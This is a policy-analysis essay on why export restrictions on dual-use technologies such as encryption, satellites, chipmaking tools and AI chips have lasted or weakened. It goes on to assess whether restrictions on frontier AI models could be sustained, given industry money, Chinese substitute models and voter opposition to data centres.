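Companies on both sides usually give security reasons for positions that also favour their own business. Those reasons may still be true, but they are hard to judge until the company's position and its business interests conflict. A company is probably sincere if it keeps its position when doing so costs it money, and probably insincere if it changes position when its business has changed but the threat hasn't.

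### The Key Recovery Alliance

In October 1996, as Vice President Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption if they worked on key recovery, eleven companies formed the Key Recovery Alliance. Business Wire's *High-Tech Leaders Join Forces to Enable International Strong Encryption* (1996) lists Apple, IBM, Hewlett-Packard, Sun and the delivery company UPS among the founders. Microsoft, which led the campaign to remove encryption export controls entirely, was not a founder.

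The founders had different commercial reasons for joining. Trusted Information Systems (TIS) already sold key-recovery products, and its president called a worldwide standard "essential". Groupe Bull of France hoped to become a leading supplier. Computer makers could start exporting stronger products immediately, and UPS wanted to do business securely over the internet. On security, they argued that police with a court order could read messages without putting business data at risk.

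Opponents had a security argument too. In May 1997 Bellovin, Benaloh and colleagues concluded in a technical study that key recovery would mean "substantial sacrifices in security" and much higher costs. Jarvis and Martin note that the group coordinating the study received industry funding. Some of the researchers worked for AT&T and Microsoft, but one was affiliated with Hewlett-Packard, a founder of the alliance, so their views didn't simply follow their employers' interests.

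Joining the alliance was weak evidence that a company believed in key recovery. RSA Data Security joined even though its head, Jim Bidzos, had planned the campaign against export controls with Bill Gates. Bidzos said that "export controls are a fact of life" and that the alliance would let companies use whatever governments allowed. By December the alliance had 29 more members. *KRA_gak* (1996), a mailing-list summary of the alliance's announcement, lists five aims. None of them mentions the police, and one is to make key-recovery products work with products that lack key recovery.

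TIS also helped both sides. Opponents of the controls relied on its survey of foreign encryption products, and the company sold the government's preferred alternative. Network Associates, which came to own both TIS and PGP, was in the alliance in late 1998, according to *NAI Back in Key Recovery Group* (1998).

The products companies built after September 1998, when the government stopped requiring key-recovery plans, would be better evidence of whether they believed in key recovery. A business that loses the key to a stored file loses the file, so it has good reason to want a spare. It has much less reason to want one for a message in transit, which the sender can send again. Yet the Clipper chip had been meant to keep messages in transit open to the police. A company that continued to offer recoverable keys for communications when no export licence depended on it would probably have believed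 in them. The alliance was still growing in July 1998, when a Federal Register notice named seven new members, including Boeing, Fujitsu and Verisign, but the requirement was still in force then.

### Satellite builders and rocket companies

In July 1988 Hughes applied to export three satellites for launch on Chinese rockets. Two were for the Australian operator Aussat, which expected a Chinese launch to save it about $80 million, or 20% of the cost of its system. *The international trade in launch services* (Van Fenema, 1999) reports that Hughes lobbied intensely for the exports and that two American rocket makers, Martin Marietta and General Dynamics, strongly opposed them.

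The rocket makers had only recently entered the commercial market and had not yet launched commercially. They had won some orders because Europe's Ariane rocket was almost fully booked until 1991, but now faced a cheap, state-owned competitor. The security argument in their favour was that the armed forces needed a healthy American rocket industry to be sure of reaching space.

Supporters of the Chinese launches replied that strict safeguards would protect the satellites' technology. A partner in AsiaSat, which had ordered the third satellite, told Congress that Chinese staff would only operate the crane that lifted it onto the rocket. This assurance did not cover help with the rockets after a launch, which was what worried the Pentagon about the failure reviews of 1995 and 1996.

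The behaviour of two rocket makers suggests that commercial interest mattered a great deal. McDonnell Douglas opposed the licences less openly than the others because it also helped make aircraft in China. Martin Marietta bought General Electric's satellite business in 1993, and when sanctions blocked satellite exports to China that August, its chairman lobbied against them. The company had more to gain from Chinese launches than in 1988, while the military's need for American rockets was much the same.

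President Reagan approved the licences but had his trade negotiator seek an agreement on how China would sell its launches. This gave the rocket makers some protection from low prices, but they had wanted the licences refused. A refusal might not have helped them anyway, because Hughes and its customers would probably have turned to Ariane. Van Fenema reports that by 1996 the satellite builders' lobbying had helped persuade the Clinton administration to promise an end to these launch agreements. Hughes also placed large advance orders that helped finance new rockets, including Boeing's Delta 3, so part of the American launch industry had a stake in Hughes's success.

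Loral, which had opposed restrictions, later asked for one. In 2007 it lost an Indonesian contract to Thales Alenia Space, which had teamed up with China's launch company and offered a satellite with no controlled American parts. Loral, whose own satellites could not use Chinese rockets, urged Washington to block Thales Alenia from using them too. "We want a level playing field", the company said in *Loral Urges U.S. To Block Thales Alenia Use of Chinese Launcher*. A reply in SpaceNews argued that Loral was asking the government to reinforce the policy that had caused its problem, and should instead lobby for China's return to the launch market.

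### American toolmakers and equal limits

American makers of chipmaking equipment have the same complaint about their Dutch and Japanese competitors. In early 2021 SEMI, the toolmakers' trade group, asked the incoming Biden administration for controls shared by all the main producing countries. SEMI warned that foreign rivals were advertising goods as "free from US export controls", according to Rappler.

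The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on Semiconductor Manufacturing IFR* (2024) gives the security case for this demand. Foreign sales, which make up more than 80% of the American chip industry's total, pay for the research that keeps the United States ahead. A rule that binds only American firms, it argues, shrinks that income and lets Chinese customers buy elsewhere. The association also wanted American firms treated equally, and asked officials to speed up licences for competing products whenever they licensed one company's product.

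*Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, supports part of the complaint, using sales data the committee obtained from the five largest toolmakers. In 2024 the three American ones (Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research) sold $786 million of equipment to Chinese companies that were on an American restricted list at the time. Tokyo Electron sold such companies $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion. Since 2022 the American firms' sales to these buyers had fallen by 56%, while the foreign firms' sales had more than tripled.

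The difference nearly disappears when the count includes Chinese companies that Washington restricted slightly later. Buyers listed by February 2025 accounted for 20% of worldwide revenue in 2024 at two of the American toolmakers, and 19% at ASML and Tokyo Electron combined. The American firms had obeyed the rules, but they depended about as heavily on customers that Washington would soon restrict.

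Governments could equalize the limits by tightening the allies' rules or loosening American ones, and American toolmakers would benefit from either. They would benefit less from new limits that applied equally to everyone. The first version of the MATCH Act, in April 2026, would have limited sales of cryogenic etching tools, which both Lam and Tokyo Electron make, to all of China. Freifeld reported for Reuters that the bill had alarmed the industry in the United States and abroad, and that a revised version dropped this limit but kept limits on foreign rivals. It isn't clear who asked for the change, but a company that cared only about equal treatment would have no reason to object to the original limit.

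Applied Materials, KLA and Lam earned $19 billion in China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. Limits on ASML may reduce their sales, because a Chinese factory that can't get lithography machines has less use for etching tools. The three companies have a stronger commercial reason to want limits on Tokyo Electron's sales, because it competes with them directly.

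The industry has also warned for years that controls would hurt American companies and help create Chinese rivals. Fortune (2025) wrote that these warnings "rang hollow" while revenue kept setting records, though by early 2025 some toolmakers' forecasts had begun to weaken. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls on the U.S. and Chinese Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Industries* found that China had progressed most in sectors with no export controls. This evidence makes the warnings less convincing, though the companies may sincerely believe them.

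### The GAIN AI Act

Nvidia and some of its largest customers disagreed over the GAIN AI Act. The bill, sponsored by Senator Jim Banks, would have required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) lists Microsoft and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation among the bill's supporters, and Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association among its opponents. Amazon privately told Senate staff that it supported the bill, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Shanthi M (2026). Microsoft and Amazon buy huge numbers of chips for their data centres, so the bill would have given them priority over Chinese competitors. The security argument for the bill was that American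 companies needed the chips to stay ahead of China in AI.

Nvidia replied that American buyers could already get all the chips they wanted. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control* called this "technically true", since China could then buy only weaker models that American customers didn't need. But the White House was already considering sales to China of the H200, which American companies also bought. MacKenzie's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, pointed out that Nvidia was also developing a still more powerful chip for China, the B30A.

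If supplies were as plentiful as Nvidia said, the bill would have caused it little more than paperwork and delay, and would have barely helped Microsoft and Amazon. The effort on both sides suggests they expected shortages. Data on waiting times for American orders would help settle whether supplies were short.

The White House took Nvidia's side. In September 2025 its AI adviser, David Sacks, urged Senate Republicans to drop the GAIN AI Act, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The Senate still included GAIN in its annual defence bill, which passed by 77 votes to 20, as Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reported that October. The House version did not contain GAIN, so negotiators had to decide whether to keep it. In November White House officials pressed Congress to reject it, according to Bloomberg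 Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025).

Jensen Huang met President Trump on 3 December and also spoke to reporters outside the House speaker's office in the Capitol. Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* reports that lawmakers left GAIN out of the final bill. Nvidia's team reported $4.97 million in federal lobbying spending for 2025, but lobbying reports don't divide spending by bill, so the amount spent on GAIN can't be determined from them.

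Banks says the administration put GAIN's main principles into the January 2026 rule on H200 sales. His next bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would require the Commerce Department to certify that exports of less advanced AI chips would not reduce American supplies or divert factory capacity, WBIW reported.

### Anthropic, Nvidia and open-weight models

Anthropic wants stricter limits than GAIN would have set. In July 2026 Dario Amodei wrote, "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China", warning that the chips could speed up Chinese AI development. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) contrasts Amodei's position with Huang's argument that limits would give Huawei a protected market to grow in. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G", Huang told House investigators in December.

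Both positions suit the companies that hold them. Chinese AI developers compete with Anthropic, and fewer chips would slow them down. Anthropic also needs a lot of computing power, so it may benefit if more chips stay in the United States. Nvidia has a financial interest in Huang's argument. H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026, but Huang estimates that full access to China would be worth far more.

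Anthropic's response to restrictions on its own products is mixed evidence of its sincerity. It disputed the case for the June 2026 licence requirement but later agreed to more testing. Anthropic would show its sincerity more persuasively by supporting a chip rule that raised its own costs, such as one requiring strict tracking in the foreign data centres it might want to rent.

Developers also disagree about open-weight models. Closed developers such as Anthropic charge for access to their models, so a ban on publishing weights would cost them nothing and would remove competing models that are free to use. Companies that favour open weights make money in other ways. Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models, earned most of its income from advertising, and Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs an open model.

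The security case against open weights is that nobody can recall them once they are public, and users can remove their safeguards. Supporters say that open weights let outside researchers examine the models, and that no company or government can suddenly cut users off, as happened to Fable's users in June.

The Biden administration's short-lived rule on model weights exempted open models, so it did not match closed developers' commercial interests. A closed developer's concern about open models would be more credible if it accepted the same limits on its own models of equal ability. An open-weight developer could show similar commitment to its principles by releasing the weights of the world's best model even if it could earn more by keeping them private.

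### What the divisions changed

In the encryption dispute, the split within industry helped the government defend its policy for about two years. Jarvis and Martin record that an aide to Gore said of the alliance, "I think we have a critical mass of companies willing to work with us". But many members had joined mainly to export their products, so their support was unlikely to last once membership no longer helped them do so.

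The rocket companies won conditions on Chinese launches but couldn't stop the launches. Congress worried about American launch jobs, but it tightened the satellite rules in 1998 mainly because of the failure reviews. It did so even though the satellite and rocket businesses had more interests in common than they had ten years earlier.

Companies can also come to support a restriction after it has cost them sales, as Loral and the American toolmakers did when they asked for limits on their rivals. Their support can help a restriction spread to other countries, but it is less reliable for keeping the original rule, because the same companies would usually accept looser limits for everyone.

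The votes on AI chips are the clearest evidence that division within industry doesn't decide the outcome alone. Corporate allies help officials answer the charge that a restriction hurts American business, but GAIN failed in 2025 despite support from Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers. The White House opposed it. In July 2026 three measures on chips and chipmaking tools were heading into the Senate's defence bill, although Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a press report on the senator's website, described "significant opposition in the tech industry to all three bills".

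## What the cases share and where they differ

Divisions within industry don't decide the outcome alone, so the table below compares other features of the eleven main cases. Its market figures are only rough guides, because some are in dollars and others are numbers of orders or users.

| Case | Years held | Civilian market | Suppliers | Foreign substitutes at the time | Narrower tool | Main defenders | Outcome |
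|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail encryption | About 50, to 2000 | Mass-market software | Hundreds | Many | Review before sale | NSA, FBI | Mostly ended |
| Fast computers | Since the Cold War | 3,967 exports in 21 months, 1996–97 | Mostly American, three Japanese | Few, but clusters were possible | Ban on sales to weapons programmes | Congress | Limit rose repeatedly |
| Accurate civilian GPS | 10, with breaks, to 2000 | $8 billion | One | Corrections, mostly not foreign | Regional jamming | Defense Department | Ended |
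| Satellites under arms rules | 15, to 2014 | About 25 orders in 1997 | A few, American and European | European satellites | Commerce licences | Congress | Looser, except for China |
| Satellite images | 26, to 2020 | Small, with governments the main buyers | Many by 2020 | Many by 2020 | Temporary conditions | Defense and State Departments | General limit ended |
| Lidar | 0 (proposed in 2015) | Self-driving cars | Several | Unclear in 2015 | Test of military design | State Department | Narrower final rule |
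| Fast thermal cameras | Still in force | Low billions of dollars | Several | French and Chinese cameras | Cameras that work only in a car | Wassenaar governments | Looser for allies |
| Jet-engine know-how | More than 50 | $65 billion in orders for one engine family by 1999 | A few | Few | Sale of finished engines | Defense Department | Held |
| EUV machines | 7 so far | Part of ASML's €28 billion in 2024 sales | One | None | None | American officials and toolmakers | Held |
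| AI chips | 4 so far | $50 billion a year in China, by Nvidia's estimate | A few | Huawei chips, in short supply | Case-by-case licences | Congress | Looser in 2025–26, tighter limits pending |
| Anthropic's models | 18 days | Hundreds of millions of users | A few | Rival models, some Chinese | Testing before release | Commerce Department | Withdrawn |

### Foreign substitutes and market size

Market size alone is a poor predictor of whether a restriction will weaken. Jet engines and EUV machines have some of the largest markets in the table, and the core restrictions on both have held. The market for American satellite images of Israel was tiny, yet the government loosened its limit on how sharp they could be because foreign companies were already selling sharper ones.

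The availability of substitutes is a better guide. *Hit It with Your Best Shot* (Kilcrease, 2026) compares 20 cases of American economic pressure on other countries, rating each on 11 criteria. Four of the cases involved denying technology to a rival. Kilcrease rates the controls on AI chips and chipmaking as a success, the Cold War controls and the restrictions on Chinese telecoms companies as mixed, and the controls on Russia since 2022 as a failure. The most important factor in these four was whether the United States and its partners controlled the supply. They didn't control the supply of ordinary chips Russia needed, which passed through many distributors and were also available from China.

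Those ratings measure whether a restriction achieved its purpose, not whether it lasted. A restriction can stay in force long after substitutes have made it ineffective. The 9-hertz limit on thermal cameras remains, for example, although Chinese companies sell faster ones. The controls on Western chips also stayed in force, even though the chips kept turning up in Russian weapons.

Congress tried to make the removal of controls more automatic. A 1988 amendment barred the United States from keeping a unilateral security control on an item that was available abroad, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991). But GAO found in February 1988 that foreign-availability cases took 16 months on average, although a 1979 law had envisaged 90 days. The Commerce Department was also reluctant to publish a finding without the Defense Department's agreement. Foreign availability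 didn't count under arms-export law, which covered encryption until 1996 and satellites from 1999.

GPS fits this pattern least well, because the United States stopped degrading the signal before Europe had built a rival. Users could get around the degradation, but often with corrections from other American agencies. Computer buyers likewise had few foreign suppliers but could link small American machines together. Even a workaround that no foreign company supplies can therefore weaken a restriction.

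Market size still matters indirectly. *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (Gallagher, Rand and colleagues, 2023) points out that a large civilian market encourages companies to invest their own money and lets them produce more cheaply. Over time this tends to create more suppliers, unless the product is as hard to make as an EUV machine.

### Whether the government has another tool

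Governments give up a restriction more readily when something else protects the same interest. The military accepted an accurate civilian GPS signal once it could block the signal regionally, and the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models after the company promised more testing.

An alternative speeds up relaxation mainly when the people who control the restriction are free to switch to it. Communications satellites spent 15 years under arms rules, even though Commerce Department licences were an alternative throughout and had been strict enough to stop Hughes's $450 million Asian project in 1999. Congress had taken the choice away from the president, so officials who preferred the narrower tool couldn't adopt it.

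Commercial demand may also be why an alternative exists. For example, the Pentagon developed regional denial of GPS partly to benefit civilian users.

### Numerical limits and know-how

Fixed numerical limits usually weaken as products improve. Officials repeatedly raised the computer limit, and they abandoned key length as a limit on retail encryption. A company can also redesign its product to comply with a numerical limit. The Commerce Department found that the chips Nvidia sold to China after the 2022 rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*. Officials responded by restricting more chips, so numerical limits can also tighten.

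The 9-hertz limit has lasted longer than most because better electronics don't make it obsolete. A slow camera is still awkward for aiming at a moving target, and an electrician looking for a hot wire doesn't need a faster camera. A numerical limit lasts longer if it restricts something that weapons need and most civilian customers don't.

Controls on know-how have worked well for jet engines. They also outlasted the arms rules on satellites, since help with analysing a failed launch stayed under ITAR in 2014. In 1976, a Pentagon task force under Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments had recommended this approach. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) explains that the task force wanted to control the ability to design and manufacture a product more than the product itself.

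Encryption is the clearest failure of this approach, because the know-how was in code that anyone could copy. Even know-how that workers learn in a factory can leave with them. Kilcrease cites press reports that China's EUV project relies on former ASML employees.

Focusing controls on know-how can also widen them, which makes them harder to sustain. The same skills often serve civilian and military production, and the Bucy report argued that even commercial use of computers could improve the Soviet Union's "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States pressed its CoCom partners to restrict personal computers more tightly.

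### Scandals and rising threats

Scandals helped tighten the satellite rules in 1998 and build support for new chip limits in 2026. But many scandals change little. Galeev and Sastry describe a semiconductor smuggling operation from 1977 to 1980 and a diversion of VAX computers in 1983. Both helped Soviet missile and aerospace design, but neither drew a strong American response. The Toshiba-Kongsberg case drew one, partly because Americans were already worried about Japanese competition. Even then, Kilcrease notes, Congress softened its import ban because the Pentagon relied on the two companies' products. A scandal probably has more effect when critics already have a proposal, as they did with the AI Overwatch Act.

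Changes in the perceived threat have had broader effects. Controls on the Soviet Union eased during the détente of the 1970s and tightened after the invasion of Afghanistan. Controls on China tightened during the Korean War, eased as relations improved in the 1970s and 1980s, and tightened again after the Tiananmen crackdown. These shifts did not coincide with changes in commercial demand.

Lind and Mastanduno argue that controls tend to expand over time. Officials find military uses for more civilian products, presidents use controls to punish bad behaviour, and politicians compete to look tough. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to buy American goods. It grew from fewer than 1,000 entries in 2019 to about 3,300 in March 2025, according to Scowcroft's *Export Controls Beyond Security*. That growth is evidence against any general rule that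 markets weaken restrictions.

Lists can also grow because officials face no consequences for adding to them. The National Academies found that defence and intelligence agencies did not have to say which items mattered most, so they had a reason to list anything that might be of use. CoCom's early lists even included typewriters. Removing an item like that may help commerce without harming security.

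### Separating the causes

Kilcrease found that affected companies almost always lobbied for fewer controls. If so, lobbying alone can't explain why some controls lasted and others didn't. Differences in who lobbied, how hard, and who opposed them could still matter. Kilcrease attributes most of the recent reversals on technology for China to domestic interests, because China's behaviour hadn't changed.

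Retaliation can also weaken restrictions. In 2025 the second Trump administration extended the Entity List to companies at least half-owned by those already on it, which could have covered more than 20,000 Chinese organisations. China responded with controls on rare earths, and the administration suspended the extension. American exporters benefited from the suspension, but the pressure for it came from Beijing.

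Exporters often overstated their losses, but warnings about lost markets can help cause those losses. A customer who hears that Washington may cut off American supplies has a reason to buy elsewhere before officials refuse any licence. Kilcrease thinks American companies could lose sales as a result, even of older chips that the rules don't cover.

The evidence that controls create lasting rivals is weaker. James Lewis, in his CEPA essay, says foreign companies were displacing American encryption makers until the rules changed, and that the Americans then outcompeted them. If he is right, the damage was reversible. In chipmaking, CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* notes that AMEC, a Chinese toolmaker, received money from a state investment fund in 2015, well before the main American controls. Affected chip companies have also kept up their research spending, largely because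 of worldwide demand for AI.

Distrust can outlast the restriction that caused it. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity* that the mere possibility of losing GPS led Europe to fund Galileo, China to build BeiDou and Russia to revive its own system, GLONASS. This is persuasive for Europe, but China and Russia would probably have wanted independent signals for their armed forces no matter how accurate civilian GPS was.

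The benefits of controls are even harder to measure than the losses. In 1978 the official who ran the Pentagon's export controls estimated that they had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. AFSA's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* reports that the CIA was "consistently bearish" about controls because the Soviet Union usually found substitutes. Because the government's own experts disagreed, exporters could easily argue that a control achieved nothing.

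### Encryption and computers without the lobbying

By September 1999, the courts and faster code-breaking machines were also threatening the encryption controls. Without the companies' campaign, the government would probably still have lifted the controls on published source code, either after losing in court or to avoid losing. Free encryption programs would have kept spreading. But the limits on finished products such as Microsoft's could easily have lasted until September 2001. The Bush administration declined to impose new encryption controls after the attacks that month, but lifting existing ones would have been harder. Lobbying therefore probably broadened the relaxation and brought it forward, perhaps by several years.

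Faster chips alone would have justified raising the July 1999 computer limit to about 46,000 MTOPS by January 2002, but officials set it at 190,000 that month. Lobbying therefore explains at most the additional fourfold increase, and probably less, because President Clinton wanted to end the computer controls and most Wassenaar members had proposed dropping them. A limit of 46,000 would already have exempted ordinary desktop computers, so the additional increase mainly helped companies that sold large servers.

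### The restrictions that never became famous

Famous disputes are a poor sample of all restrictions. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Commerce Department's control list had about 2,500 entries in the late 1990s, and the department handled 10,000 to 12,000 licence applications a year. Most entries never caused a national argument, and critics such as Lewis have little reason to write about controls that work without controversy.

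*Revising Export Control Lists* (2018) calls the lists perhaps the most under-studied part of the export-control system. Nobody appears to have followed a representative sample of entries to learn which lapsed and why. Kilcrease's study comes closest, but it includes only four technology cases, chosen because they were major disputes between states, and its ratings depend on one researcher's judgement.

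Technologies with little civilian demand are also missing from the table. Gallagher and colleagues assessed controls on five emerging technologies: satellite navigation and timing, quantum computing, quantum sensing, computer vision and hypersonics (very fast missiles and aircraft). They found controls both feasible and desirable only for hypersonics, and only to stop the technology spreading to more countries, since China and Russia already had it. Hypersonics also has the smallest civilian market of the five.

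Nearly every technology in the table has substantial civilian demand, so the table can't show how restrictions fare without such demand. This lack of variation also makes market size look less important than it may be. A fair test would add many restrictions on products that only armies want.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe avoided part of this problem by defining their full set of cases before looking at results. They examined 24 weapons technologies and asked when governments could agree to limit them. Some technologies changed enough over time to count twice, which produced 29 episodes. In five of these, the technology was in wide use and its military and civilian versions were hard to tell apart. Only one of the five, biological weapons, led to an agreement, and that agreement had no system for checking compliance.

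The researchers rated the evidence as strong support for their theory in 23 of the 29 episodes, though they did the rating themselves. They studied mostly arms control agreements and left out cryptography, components and manufacturing equipment, which make up much of the table above. They explain that including such technologies would have made their theory look stronger than it was, because governments had little interest in limiting them by treaty.

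Recent restrictions have also had less time to fail. The EUV ban has held for seven years, and the AI chip limits have held for four, though their form has changed. The encryption controls lasted more than four decades before they failed.

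## Whether lasting restriction of frontier AI is politically sustainable

Limits on AI chips have lasted four years, and the licence requirement on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. Neither is long enough to show which restrictions will survive, so a forecast has to be based on who would lose from a restriction and who would defend it, which depends on the kind of restriction.

| Restriction | What companies must do | Closest example so far |
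|---|---|---|
| Ban on building or selling | Stop training models above some level of ability, or stop offering them | The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 |
| Limits by destination | Refuse customers in certain countries | Chip controls on China |
| Tiered access | Keep the full version for approved users | Fable for the public, Mythos for approved organisations |
| Required testing | Wait for examiners before each launch | Voluntary testing by the Commerce Department |

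### The money at stake

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Its revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the same quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (The Straits Times, *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*, 2026). By November its sales were running at $81 billion a year (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, 2026).

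Anthropic has also promised to spend nearly $900 billion, about 11 times its annual revenue at the November rate, so it needs sales to keep growing quickly. Yet Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that the company had returned to an operating loss. OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion through October and November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections. Companies in this position would struggle to survive a long halt.

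Lasting restrictions would also hurt AI developers' suppliers. Much of Nvidia's revenue comes from companies building data centres. Anthropic listed its shares in November, reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, so its losses would now also fall on stock-market investors. President Trump's push for Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia suggested that falling AI share prices worry him too.

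The four restrictions would cost very different amounts. At the November revenue rate, a ban on all sales would cost Anthropic about $6.8 billion a month. If a new model would raise revenue by a fifth, delaying its launch by 30 days for testing would cost about $1.4 billion, or less if customers postponed their purchases.

### What the companies have on their side

The same frontier model can summarise a phone call, write software and find flaws in a bank's systems, so a rule against using it to find flaws can also affect customers who only want their calls summarised. The government is also a customer, and officials who depend on a model have their own reason to keep its maker in business.

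The industry also has money for politics. AI super PACs, political committees with no limit on their election spending, spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in 2026, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic takes in that much in about eight and a half hours, so the industry could afford far more.

Money from the AI industry went to both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, whose main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. In a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law, while Public First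 spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

After that race the super PACs became more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that most of the money crypto and AI groups spent on competitive races went to candidates who lost. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

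The election results give legislators who vote for AI restrictions less reason to fear a well-funded opponent. But companies can still win over officials directly, as Nvidia did with the H200, and they can earn the gratitude of winners by spending on safe seats.

### Chinese models as substitutes

Foreign substitutes undermined earlier restrictions more reliably than lobbying did, and American companies can now download capable Chinese models for free. On 20 November 2026, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairs of the House committees on China and homeland security, released a joint investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), they examined whether American strategy left firms to choose between expensive American models and cheap,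 capable Chinese ones, and concluded that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete on both price and performance.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes two companies' use of Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, which help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and it estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures would not include this use.

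These companies chose Chinese models because they wanted something cheap and adaptable for work that doesn't need the best model, not because Washington had cut them off from American ones. Their experience shows how easily customers could leave if a restriction made American models scarcer or more expensive, but it provides little evidence about limits on a few dangerous abilities that Airbnb never needed.

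For those abilities, how quickly Chinese developers catch up is a better guide. In September, an American developer judged that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was too dangerous for general release five months earlier (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Anyone who downloads Zhipu's model can remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. If that gap is typical, withholding a hacking ability gives defenders about five months to fix the flaws it would expose.

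Chinese models may become less convenient substitutes. Moolenaar and Garbarino wrote that some Chinese licences now require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models. They also attributed much of China's apparent progress to copying the outputs of American models, which would become harder if American companies kept their strongest models to themselves. Both chairmen favour a tougher line on China, so they have reason to stress copying over Chinese skill.

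Proposed responses to Chinese substitutes for American AI include further restrictions. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists proposals to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build American open-weight models. The American models would help American firms compete, but they would be just as hard to recall as the Chinese ones.

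The chairmen compare the situation with Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese telecoms equipment makers. A House committee called their equipment a threat in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. Demand delayed that restriction for years and made it more expensive, but did not prevent it.

### What the defenders of restriction have

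Only a few companies make frontier models, and most host the models themselves, so a government can restrict access by sending each company a letter. Tiered access also leaves the companies a product to sell. Anthropic's $17 billion quarter began on 1 July, the day Fable 5 returned, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations. Anthropic might have earned more by selling Mythos 5 to everyone, but it still grew under the restriction.

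Voters are a newer source of support. On 3 November 2026 they sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). In Piqua, Ohio, residents recalled the mayor and two commissioners who had backed a $1 billion Meta project. Texas elected Gina Hinojosa as governor after she campaigned for a moratorium on new data centres. In an NBC News exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a data centre in their community, and 56% called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress.

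These votes are weaker evidence about AI models than they look. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that residents put more than half of the measures on the ballot themselves, so the votes took place mostly where opposition was already strong. An organiser in Florida told Mahoney that people kept bringing up their utility bills. In Texas, James Talarico, who won a Senate seat, wanted to end a data-centre tax exemption whose cost is approaching $3.3 billion (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). A voter who objects to a higher electricity bill may have no opinion on who should be allowed to use Mythos. The exit poll also combined AI and data centres in one question. Earlier polls in Iowa and Ohio, where voters put AI safety ahead of winning the AI race, are more relevant.

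Olson's theory helps explain why data centres drew such effective opposition. Their noise, water use and power lines affect one town, whose residents know each other and can vote the project down, whereas the benefit of keeping a hacking tool from strangers is spread across the country. Local votes could still slow frontier AI by limiting where companies can build. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned American capacity.

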